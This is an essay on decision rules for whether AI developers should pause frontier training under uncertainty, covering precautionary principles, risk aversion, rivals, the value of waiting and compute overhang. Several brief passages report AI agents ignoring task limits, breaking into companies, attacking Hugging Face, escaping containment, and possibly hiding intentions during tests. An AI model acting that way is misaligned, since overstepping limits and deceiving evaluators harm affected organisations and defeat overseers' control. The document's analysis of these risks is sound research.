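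He was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for a theory of justice. Rawls's defenders can reply that he considered the rule reasonable only under certain conditions. The flight to Chicago does not meet them, because airlines' safety records are well known and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job.

Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to build what he calls the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, people should choose by maximin when four conditions hold:

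1. They cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner thinks this fits familiar cases such as buying insurance. He also thinks it explains disputes over climate policy, in which people mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold.

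The largest training runs come close to meeting the condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Nobody can reliably forecast when a model will acquire a particular dangerous ability, and specialists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely. But unreliable estimates still contain some information. If the available evidence about a run put the chance of catastrophe between one in a million and one in 10,000, it would be odd to ignore that range and consider only the worst outcome.

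Human extinction is clearly unacceptable. The case that it is a realistic outcome is weaker for the next model in a series than for systems far more capable than people.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A halt is supposed to guarantee at least roughly the present world, with the AI that already exists. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with that, but somebody with an incurable disease would not be. Many people hope AI will bring large improvements in medicine and living standards, and the developers who would have to halt expect such gains too. A short halt meets the condition more easily than a long one because it delays the gains instead of giving them up.

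Jonathan Aldred offers another reading of this condition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. On his reading, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them, so people may care a great deal about the gains and still choose by maximin. This fits extinction better than Gardiner's wording does, but it also makes the rule depend more on the requirement that outcomes be realistic. If no gain can outweigh a catastrophe, even a very small chance of one is enough to forbid training, and without that requirement the rule would forbid almost everything.

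Steel objects instead that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. He says they require that the precaution will certainly prevent the catastrophe and will sacrifice very little. In such a case, rules that normally conflict with maximin lead to the same choice. In the training example, if a benign model were worth only 5 and halting itself caused no loss, halting would have the higher expected value at every probability from 1 to 30 per cent, and even maximality would require it. So the core principle is sound where it applies, but it gives little guidance when the benefits of training are large, which is when people disagree about halting.

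*There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that any single rule captures precaution. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that nobody can rank from weak to strong. Together, these practices are supposed to match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

### Unknown odds and known risks

People may avoid a gamble because they do not know the odds, or because they dislike risk even when they know them. Decision theorists call a lack of known odds ambiguity. Buchak explains that attitudes to ambiguity and to risk are independent, so a person can have any combination of the two.

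Mogensen recounts a famous example of ambiguity aversion by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both bets they choose the option with known odds, but no single estimate of the number of black balls justifies both choices. The first makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they expect more than 30. Philosophers disagree about whether this pattern is rational. Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for a robust choice rather than try to avoid ambiguity.

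Aversion to risk is different. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) sets out a rule for it called risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. For the training run, with only one possible improvement, the formula is

−1,000 + r(1 − p) × 1,100

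If r(1 − p) = 1 − p, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person gives the improvement less weight than its probability, for example by using r(1 − p) = (1 − p)². With that function, the developer should halt if the chance of catastrophe is above about 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under ordinary expected value.

Aversion to ambiguity and aversion to risk lead to different decisions when the developer learns the odds. Suppose a new theory of training showed that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 8 per cent. A developer who disliked only ambiguity would then train, because the odds are known and the expected value is +12, while one who disliked risk would still halt, because the risk-weighted value is about −69.

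The unpredictability rule treats a developer's ignorance as the reason to stop. That is roughly the right reason if precaution should be based on aversion to ambiguity. If it should be based on aversion to risk, ignorance is irrelevant, and a developer that knows its model has an 8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has as much reason to halt as one that fears a catastrophe but doesn't know how likely it is. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that aversion to risk is the better basis for the precautionary principle because it picks out the ethical facts that the principle's supporters care about.

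Another reason for caution is that the developer is risking other people's lives. Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how much risk they accept for themselves. But when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, she thinks we should assume the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late.

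Buchak applies this to future generations, whom we cannot consult about climate change. In her example, unlimited emissions carry a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and are worth 500 if no disaster happens. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1 per cent, but is worth 0 if no disaster happens. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected value, −25 against −100. A sufficiently cautious person would still choose the limits, and Buchak concludes that we must assume future people are that cautious.

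She tentatively suggests that the most cautious reasonable attitude gives the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. An attitude close to that limit, r(1 − p) = (1 − p)^2.5, would lower the developer's threshold for halting to about 4 per cent. She rejects maximin as unreasonable because it gives good outcomes no weight. She admits that she cannot explain why people may complain that somebody took a risk on their behalf, but not that somebody missed an opportunity. A patient who would gladly have accepted the risk for the sake of a cure might therefore still have a valid complaint about a halt.

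### Peterson's charge of incoherence

In 2006 Peterson argued that the precautionary principle conflicts with basic requirements of rational choice, so nobody can use it to choose between actions. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the argument and rejects it. Peterson's minimal version of precaution is that if one action is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other. The fatal outcomes must be equally bad, and their probabilities must not be negligible. Peterson proved that this is inconsistent with three further assumptions taken together:

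- **Total order:** people can rank all their options consistently.
- **Dominance:** people never prefer an option to one that is at least as good in every state.
- **The Archimedean condition:** if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

A choice between two ways of training a model illustrates the conflict. The fast method has a 90 per cent chance of +100 and a 10 per cent chance of −1,000. The slow one has a 40 per cent chance of +100, a 55 per cent chance of 0 and a 5 per cent chance of −1,000. Each has an expected value of −10, so a developer who judges by expected value is indifferent between them. But Peterson's version of precaution requires the developer to prefer the slow method, because catastrophe is half as likely, so the developer cannot follow both rules.

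Boyer-Kassem objects that the Archimedean condition assumes what it is meant to prove. People who believe in precaution hold that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to outweigh, so they have no reason to accept a condition under which benefits and catastrophes trade off exactly. He also points out that Peterson's version compares only the likeliest fatal outcome of each action. A training run with one route to catastrophe, with a probability of 10 per cent, would then be ranked as worse than a run with four separate routes of 6 per cent each, although the second run is more dangerous overall.

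He also objects that Peterson's theorem requires people to know all the possible outcomes, while precaution matters most when they do not. When companies began to use chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible effect. AI abilities that nobody has thought of are a similar worry.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, defends a more general form of Peterson's argument, which allows people to leave some probabilities and values uncompared. Even then, versions of precaution like Peterson's conflict with weak requirements on choice. Stewart also doubts that anyone can apply the precautionary principle without some list of outcomes, though the list may be vague and provisional. Stewart gives slowing down AI research as an example of a decision whose long-term effects are very hard to estimate.

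One of Stewart's results is easy to escape because it relies on an assumption that supporters of precaution can reject. The assumption is that if two actions are equally likely to end in catastrophe, precaution rules out neither. This conflicts with the obvious thought that, of two equally dangerous training runs, the one more likely to produce a cure is better. Stewart concedes that supporters of precaution can drop the assumption and use other considerations to choose between equally dangerous options. Another result does not depend on this assumption and is harder to avoid.

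Buchak's rule avoids the conflict because it gives bad outcomes extra weight without giving them absolute priority. With r(1 − p) = (1 − p)² in the example, the fast method scores −109 and the slow method about −82, so a cautious developer prefers the slow method. The same developer would switch to the fast method if its benefits were large enough. Buchak says her rule satisfies the principles in Peterson's theorem, provided that moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one always makes a gamble better. Peterson's argument is therefore a good reason to reject rules on which no benefit can justify a higher chance of catastrophe, but not to reject more moderate forms of caution.

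### A rival that trains anyway

We have assumed so far that halting guarantees safety. Suppose instead that a less careful rival will train a similar model whatever the developer does, and that the two models would be either both catastrophic or both benign, depending on the same facts about the technology. Halting would then not prevent a catastrophe, because the rival's model would still cause one.

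| | New abilities are benign | New abilities are catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Train | +100 | −1,000 |
| Halt while the rival trains | −10 | −1,000 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so they tie under maximin. A common tie-break is to compare the next-worst outcomes, and +100 is better than −10, so the developer trains. The developer also trains under the other rules, because training is now at least as good as halting whichever way the abilities turn out. Gardiner's principle no longer applies, since halting does not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

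A duty on every developer to halt is unaffected, because if all of them halt, nobody trains the dangerous model and the original table applies. The next table shows expected values for two companies that both want the best overall result, assuming a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

| | The other company halts | The other company trains |
|---|---|---|
| This company halts | −10 | −208 |
| This company trains | −120 | −120 |

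Each company does best by doing whatever the other does. If each expects the other to train, both will train and end up at −120, although they could have had −10 by halting together. A duty to halt alone would be hard to defend here, but each company should halt if the other does, and should help set up an agreement that lets each check on the other.

A promise to halt may not be enough if a company cares about its own profits. Suppose it would privately gain 150 from being the only company to train. It would then value training at +30 when the other company halts, so it would break the agreement. In that case, someone has to enforce the halt.

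The argument for training also depends on the two models being dangerous for the same reasons. Suppose instead that the risks are independent, with a 20 per cent chance that the developer's model causes a catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance that the rival's does. If both train, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28 per cent, and the expected value is −208. If the developer halts, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the expected value rises to −109, so the developer should halt even though its rival carries on.

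If the risks are independent, the threshold doesn't change. In the cases where the rival destroys everything, the developer's choice makes no difference. In all other cases, the original table applies, so the developer should still halt if its own model has more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. But maximin again ranks the two options equally, and the tie-break favours training. A developer who followed maximin could therefore add a 20 per cent risk of extinction because extinction was already possible. This is a serious defect in a rule that people adopt to be cautious.

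"Somebody else will build it" can also be an argument for halting. The tables leave out the good that the rival's model might do. If the rival will produce a similar model anyway, the world will still get most of the benefits. Suppose that a benign rival model is worth 100, that a second benign model adds nothing, and that halting still costs the developer 10. Halting is worth +90 when the rival's model is benign. If the two models' risks are independent, the developer should halt if its own model has more than about a 0.9 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A company cannot consistently claim both that halting would achieve nothing because others will build the model, and that halting would deprive the world of the model's benefits.

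The case for training is stronger if the careful developer's model would make the rival's model less dangerous, for example by helping defenders or by taking the rival's customers. If training cut the total chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, the expected value of training would be −10, against −208 for halting. Whether a model would have that effect depends on facts about the particular companies, not on the choice of decision rule.

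### When neither choice is obligatory

Mogensen compares two charities to show how little maximality requires of people who are deeply uncertain. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500 by distributing mosquito nets. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant one wish to a seriously ill child. Most of the expected difference between the two gifts comes from long-term effects, such as tiny changes in the risk of human extinction, rather than from the immediate benefits that make the nets seem obviously better.

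Like Greaves, Mogensen thinks the evidence about these effects is too mixed to support precise probabilities. A reasonable range of probabilities will therefore include some on which Make-A-Wish does more good than the nets. Under maximality, a donor who only wants to do the most good is not obliged to choose the nets over Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. He suspects that the same holds for efforts to reduce the risk of extinction, including extinction from AI, because there is so little evidence about whether they work.

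Maximality likewise permits a developer who puts the chance of catastrophe between 1 and 30 per cent either to train or to halt. Less predictable abilities widen that range, which makes it less likely that one option is better throughout. Unpredictability weakens the duty to halt under this rule, and the duty arises only when evidence raises the bottom of the range above 10 per cent. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, by contrast, the developer must halt until evidence brings the top of the range below 10 per cent. The choice of rule therefore determines who has to produce evidence, so the dispute over the burden of proof depends on which decision rule is right.

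Nobody has a good theory of how wide the range should be. One proposal is to include every chance the evidence leaves open, but Mogensen describes a counterexample by the philosopher James Joyce. A coin with a black side and a grey side comes from an urn of biased coins. For every coin that favours black by some amount, the urn holds one that favours grey by the same amount. Any bias is possible, yet the probability of black is exactly one half. A developer therefore cannot infer a wide range just from the fact that many outcomes are possible.

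Maximality has problems too, because it can permit a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another. In an example by Adam Elga, somebody offers you two bets in a row on an event whose probability lies somewhere between 10 and 80 per cent. One bet pays $15 if the event does not happen and loses $10 if it does, and the other does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, but maximality permits you to refuse each in turn. Similarly, maximality may permit a developer to halt, losing 10, and later permit it to train the same model even though it has learned nothing since. The developer then ends up 10 worse off than if it had trained at once, whether the model is benign or catastrophic.

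Maximality can also permit half-measures that are never the best choice. Suppose the developer could train a smaller model, worth +40 in the benign case and −510 in the catastrophic one. At every probability of catastrophe from 1 to 30 per cent, either full training or halting has a higher expected value than the smaller model. But neither is better than the smaller model across the whole range, so maximality permits it. Mogensen considers a stricter rule that permits an option only if it is best at one or more probabilities in the range, which would exclude the smaller model. If the only options are full training and halting, the stricter rule permits both, as maximality does, so it would not require the developer to halt either.

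Mogensen argues that maximality is plausible enough that nobody can rule it out, though he does not claim that it is correct. He says he is inclined to believe that the nets are the better choice. In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), Thorstad and Mogensen suggest that people who are clueless about long-term effects can often rationally rely on simple decision procedures. But that proposal concerns ordinary choices, not choices about a training run that might end in human extinction.

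His argument also applies only to somebody whose sole aim is to do the most good. A developer has other obligations, including to the people it would expose to the risk, and those might require a halt even where maximality does not. A government could also require a halt by law. If training and halting are both permissible, such a law would not be an unreasonable demand on a company, and the company would then have a duty to obey it.

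## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A developer that halts today can still train its model next year, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. This is a reason to wait even for someone who judges by expected value and gives the worst case no extra weight. The argument holds only if the developer will learn something useful during the halt and the delay itself doesn't cause too much irreversible loss.

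### Arrow, Fisher and Henry on choices that close off others

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied decisions such as whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. Development is irreversible, while preserving the wilderness leaves the option to develop it later. Suppose nobody knows yet how much future generations will value the wilderness, but people will have a better idea in ten years. A planner who compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving it overlooks the advantage of being able to decide later with that knowledge.

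Arrow and Fisher called this advantage quasi-option value. Economists already used "option value" for a related benefit that depends on people's dislike of risk. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average and ignore what they might learn will choose the irreversible action too often.

The reason is easy to see in symbols. As before, u(a, s) is the value of option a in state s, and E is the average over the states, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who must choose before learning s can get at best

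max over a of E[u(a, s)]

and someone who learns s first gets

E[max over a of u(a, s)]

The second amount is never smaller than the first, because a person who learns s can ignore it. The two are equal if nothing the person might learn would change the decision. The difference between them is the value of learning s. Someone who has already made an irreversible choice gets none of that value, because they can no longer act on what they learn.

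None of this requires a dislike of risk or of unknown odds. Arrow and Fisher derived their result for a planner who cares only about the average outcome.

### A 5 per cent risk

The earlier payoffs show how much waiting can be worth. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, and the developer can also wait a year before deciding. Waiting lowers its payoff by 10.

| | Benign (95%) | Catastrophic (5%) | Expected value |
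|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | +100 | −1,000 | +45 |
| Halt for good | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | +90 | −10 | +85 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then train | +90 | −1,010 | +35 |

The developer should wait for the truth rather than train now or halt for good, though training now would be better than halting if it could not wait. Waiting loses 10 in every case, but in one case out of 20 it prevents a loss of 1,000, an average benefit of 50. If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it loses the 10 and gains nothing.

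Few checks would reveal the whole truth. Suppose the developer spends the year building a check that catches a share s of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth

35 + 50s

which is more than 45 only if s exceeds 20 per cent. In general, a wait is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by s and by the loss avoided, is greater than the cost of the delay. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, even a perfect check would only break even.

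The same reasoning limits how long a developer should wait. If a check that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models finds nothing wrong, the chance of catastrophe falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Another year's delay would then be worthwhile only if the next check caught more than 96 per cent of the remaining dangerous cases. If each year of delay loses 10, even a check certain to show whether the model is dangerous justifies a wait of less than five years.

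### Bad news and large benefits

In 1983, the economist Ben Bernanke studied when a firm should postpone an irreversible investment, such as building a factory. Waiting lets the firm avoid a loss if bad news arrives, but only delays the factory if the news is good. Bernanke concluded that only the possibility of bad news gives the firm a reason to wait, and called this the "bad news principle".

His principle answers much of the symmetry objection. Suppose a benign model were worth 1,000 instead of 100. Training now would be worth 900 and waiting to learn the truth would be worth 940, so waiting would still be better by 40. If the catastrophe were ten times worse instead, waiting would be better by 490. Unknown benefits, however large, do not cancel the value of waiting, because the developer can still get them afterwards.

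But this calculation assumes that a year's delay loses the same amount however good the model is. That is reasonable if the main loss is from idle chips, but not if the model would have cured diseases, because a year without a great benefit is a greater loss than a year without a small one. Suppose each year of delay loses a tenth of what a benign model is worth. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, waiting a year to learn whether the model is benign is then better than training now only if a benign model is worth less than 500. The size of the unknown benefits therefore does matter, but only through the part of them that a delay destroys.

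Sunstein criticised the strong precautionary principle but defended a version for irreversible harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He thinks regulators should be willing to pay for the chance to decide later when they do not know how likely such a harm is but can expect to learn more. How much depends on how bad the harm would be and what they are likely to learn. He also warns that precautions can be irreversible. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, but a country also cannot recover the money it spends on reducing them.

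### What there is to learn

A developer learns nothing by merely leaving its chips idle for a year, so the case for waiting depends on what researchers could learn in that time without training the next model.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers could now learn a great deal. He thinks the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that studying those models to solve the alignment of dangerous systems was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used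 the time for alignment.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei would use the time to test models, study what happens inside them (interpretability), align them with human values, and run AI companies more carefully. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

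Amodei wants developers to slow down without halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He proposed speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. His argument about what researchers can learn from current models doesn't depend on this preference, since they could study the same models during a halt.

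But Amodei doesn't measure how much an extra year would reduce the risk. His company would also keep selling models while it slowed down, so he is not a neutral judge of whether slowing down is enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. He and Amodei disagree about whether methods that work on today's systems will still work on much more capable ones.

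Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, gives a reason to expect less from a halt. His example is the risk that AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. To manage this risk properly, a developer would need to know which actors AI could help, with which weapons and by how much, and which models could do it. When he wrote, no such models existed, so there were no incidents or statistics to study. He thought it might be impossible to get well-grounded answers until after clearly dangerous systems existed, and by then the risk might already be significant.

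Karnofsky concluded that AI companies should adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. For example, a company could commit to testing for certain abilities and strengthening safeguards if the tests find them. A company could also revise its safety practices rapidly while training no models. But Karnofsky considered it unattractive to delay AI until risk management matured, because in other industries that took decades.

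His argument is strongest against a long halt in which nobody has a dangerous system to study. It was weaker by 2026, when researchers could examine agents that had broken into real companies. From those agents, researchers can learn why they ignored the limits of their task and whether a monitor would have caught them, but not what the next model will be able to do. A halt to learn about containment and oversight is therefore more likely to succeed than a halt to learn how to forecast abilities, which the unpredictability rule requires. During a halt, researchers can test forecasting methods on small models, as Howe did, but they can't confirm that a method works at the largest scale without training a model of that size.

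### When knowledge comes with time and when it comes with use

Economists have built formal models of how fast society should adopt a technology that may be harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that makes many sectors more productive but carries an unknown risk of misuse. If the technology is dangerous, it may cause a disaster, and some sectors may then be unable to stop using it. The potential damage varies by sector. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

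Suppose, with invented numbers, that society initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster once every 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of danger should fall to about 27 per cent. If the average rate were instead once every 200 years, the same 20 years would lower the estimate only to about 48 per cent, so waiting provides much less evidence about rare disasters.

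The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. At any time, a sector should use it if the potential damage from using it there is below a threshold. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* gives a formula for the threshold and shows that it is lower when the old technology is improving faster, since society then loses less by keeping the old technology.

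The most surprising result is that society should adopt a technology more slowly when it is improving faster, if the damage it could do is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. The technology would do more good if it is safe, but a society stuck with a harmful one would also suffer more, so it is more valuable to find out first whether it is safe. Unregulated firms adopt too fast because they don't bear all the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax on machine learning, combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors, could give the best results.

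Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much such conclusions depend on the way society learns about harms. If regulators discover harms only when people use AI, delaying adoption also delays the discovery. This kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can later stop using the technology.

These models are about using AI, but the difference between learning with time and learning with use also matters for training. If training under secure conditions would reveal a dangerous ability that thought alone would not, a developer that can reliably contain the model may have more reason to train it than to wait. But if the first sign of danger might be the catastrophe, learning by doing is useless, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. Gans's argument for speed therefore applies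 better to harms such as fraud and false medical advice than to a permanent loss of control.

### People who cannot wait

If a halt delays a cure, the harm to patients who die in the meantime is as irreversible as the harm from a catastrophe, even though humanity still gets the cure later. Amodei writes that his own father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it.

According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a new model would have prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, halting it for a year would lead to 620,000 more deaths. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, the halt would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 13,000 to save as many lives as were lost. A good halt could easily do that, but only if people learned something from it.

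In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives these deaths much more weight. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. He takes a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that successful AI would make them as unlikely to die in any given year as a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 years on average.

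Suppose the average person has another 40 years to live without AI, and let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it increases average life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI extended the remaining 40 years to 80, the highest acceptable risk would be 50 per cent, and if it extended them to 50, the limit would be 20 per cent. If ordinary medicine could extend lives without superintelligence, the patient would no longer face certain death, and waiting would cost less.

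The 97 per cent limit also shows how much average life expectancy leaves out. One critic pointed out that the same calculation would justify killing 97 per cent of people now so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will also reject the limit because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

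Those who believe in the 1,400 years must still decide when to build. About 0.8 per cent of people die each year, so on the same simple view a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises everyone's chance of surviving the launch by enough to make up for those deaths. If the risk is 20 per cent, a year of safety research must bring it below about 19.4 per cent. The best date depends on how quickly research reduces the risk:

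| Each year of research cuts the remaining risk by | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Now |
| 10 per cent | In about 10 years |
| 50 per cent | In about 4 years |

These figures come from a simplified version of Bostrom's problem, in which everyone who survives the launch gains the same lifespan. Waiting is pointless if researchers make slow progress, and only a short wait is needed if they make rapid progress. So even somebody who cares only about people alive today may favour several years of delay, provided researchers are learning something.

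Bostrom's models also include quality of life and a preference for earlier benefits. In many of the settings he tries, the best plan is to develop the ability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. That pause comes after the training that this argument might lead a developer to postpone, so it is safe only if the finished model is safe to keep. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In the introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he acknowledges that other important factors would affect the best date overall. One commenter objects that he should have put his central assumptions first, because the comparison with surgery sounds like a general conclusion and most readers would not realise how much it depends on those assumptions.

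Charles Jones, an economist, asked a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023): how much risk of extinction is faster growth worth? In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but every year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. People should go on using AI as long as

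v < g/δ

With these numbers g/δ is 10, and Jones starts v at 6. As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, so v rises until it reaches 10 and they should stop. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
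| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

People who agree about the growth and the danger could therefore differ by decades about when to stop. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, g/δ would be only 5, and nobody in the model should use AI. Jones also finds that people should accept considerably larger risks if AI makes them live longer, because they are trading one risk of death for another instead of risking their lives for more consumption.

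*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though its estimates are very speculative. The model measures how much risk the benefits could justify, but it leaves out the value of waiting because nobody in it learns whether AI is dangerous. The paper also finds that selfish people who want to live longer should accept larger risks than humanity should, which is a reason not to let a few developers decide when to deploy AGI.

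### Halts that do not end

Waiting is valuable because the developer can still train later. If a temporary halt becomes permanent, that value is lost.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany's government shut its oldest reactors, planning to keep them closed for three months. They never restarted, and parliament voted that summer to close all the country's reactors. In the United States, companies may still build nuclear power stations, but the regulations are so demanding that the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990. By contrast, the pause on recombinant DNA research ended in less than a year.

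AI could follow either pattern. Containment allowed the biologists to resume, but an AI developer that has to prove its next model safe may never be able to, especially if people fear that the model could hide its intentions during tests. Opponents of AI who worry about jobs might also want to keep a ban after the original reason for it is gone.

Suppose that in the 5 per cent example the halt becomes permanent with probability f. If the developer would otherwise learn the whole truth, waiting is worth

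(1 − f) × 85 + f × (−10)

and is better than training now if f is below 42 per cent. If the check catches only half the dangerous models, f must be below about 21 per cent. A moderate chance that the halt never ends is therefore tolerable if the developer learns a lot, but a weak check leaves much less room.

A permanent halt is not quite as final as a catastrophe, because a later generation could change its mind and train the model. That would not help those who had died in the meantime, and the benefits of AI would have to wait for a political decision that might never come.

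### Chips that keep accumulating

During a halt in training, people could still make better chips and invent algorithms that get more ability out of the same number of operations. When the halt ends, developers could train a model far more powerful than the last one they studied. This is often called a hardware or compute overhang.

The price of computing has roughly halved every two to three years since 1945. At that pace, a developer with the same budget could buy about four times as much computing power after a five-year halt. If the operations needed for a given ability also fell by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the developer could train its first model after the halt with nearly 1,000 times as much effective computing power. Without the halt, AI might advance as far or further in those five years, but in several steps, and developers could test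 a model at each one.

A large jump would make forecasting harder, because forecasts become less accurate the further they reach beyond earlier models, and developers would have no recent experience of models in between. If developers halted training because they could not predict the next model, the model they trained after the halt might be even less predictable.

The jump might be much smaller than this estimate. If companies may not train larger models, they have less reason to buy chips, and chip-makers have less money to develop better ones. Researchers also need large experiments to test whether a new algorithm works at scale, so progress on algorithms would probably slow. Scher and colleagues would restrict this research directly, which would reduce the jump further but make the halt more intrusive.

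Developers could also resume in stages. After a five-year halt, they might limit the first run to three times the effective computing power of the last model, then test the result before training a larger one. Progress would be slower than the new chips allow. This approach also needs an authority that can enforce the limit on everyone, including rivals that trained throughout the halt.

### Halts with a purpose and an end

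The value of waiting makes the most difference at moderate levels of risk. In the example, if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent, even a perfect check is not worth waiting for. Above 10 per cent, a permanent halt is better than training, so the developer should not train even if it can learn nothing. Between those figures, training now is better than a permanent halt, but a temporary halt can be better than either if the developer might learn something from it.

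For a developer in that range, not knowing what a model will be able to do justifies stopping only if there is a way to find out more before training resumes. A three-month halt to find out why agents escaped their containment, and to test a fix on existing models, has a clear question to answer and a likely end. Nobody knows which experiments would make AI predictable, so a halt until then needs a different justification, such as a high estimate of the risk or a duty not to risk other people's lives.

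Real halts and proposals differ in whether they set a time limit and in what developers could learn while they wait. The open letter of 2023 set a time limit and said that developers should use the time to write safety protocols, but if Amodei is right, they could have learned little about dangerous agents from that year's models. OpenAI put its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, but set no end date. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the end of the halt depends on progress in alignment, which might take decades. Its supporters can justify such a long wait if they think catastrophe likely enough, but at a 5 per cent risk and a cost of 10 a year, a halt of that length would cost more than learning the truth would be worth.

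A developer that wants to halt on these grounds should therefore decide in advance what it will investigate, which results would make it resume or abandon the run, and when it will reconsider if the work fails. The last decision is the hardest, because if the research produces nothing by the deadline, the developer has delayed the run and knows no more than before. At a 5 per cent risk, training would then have the higher expected value, unless the failure is a sign that the danger is harder to control than the developer had thought.

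## Stopping only on warning signs

A developer that follows the evidence rule has to decide before training which observations would make it stop, because its managers will find it easy to explain away a bad result once the developer has paid for most of a run.

### Thresholds, tests and safety margins

To work, a rule that stops training only on evidence of danger needs a threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, and a test that measures that ability. It also needs a safety margin, so that the warning comes before the model reaches the threshold, and an action the developer must then take.

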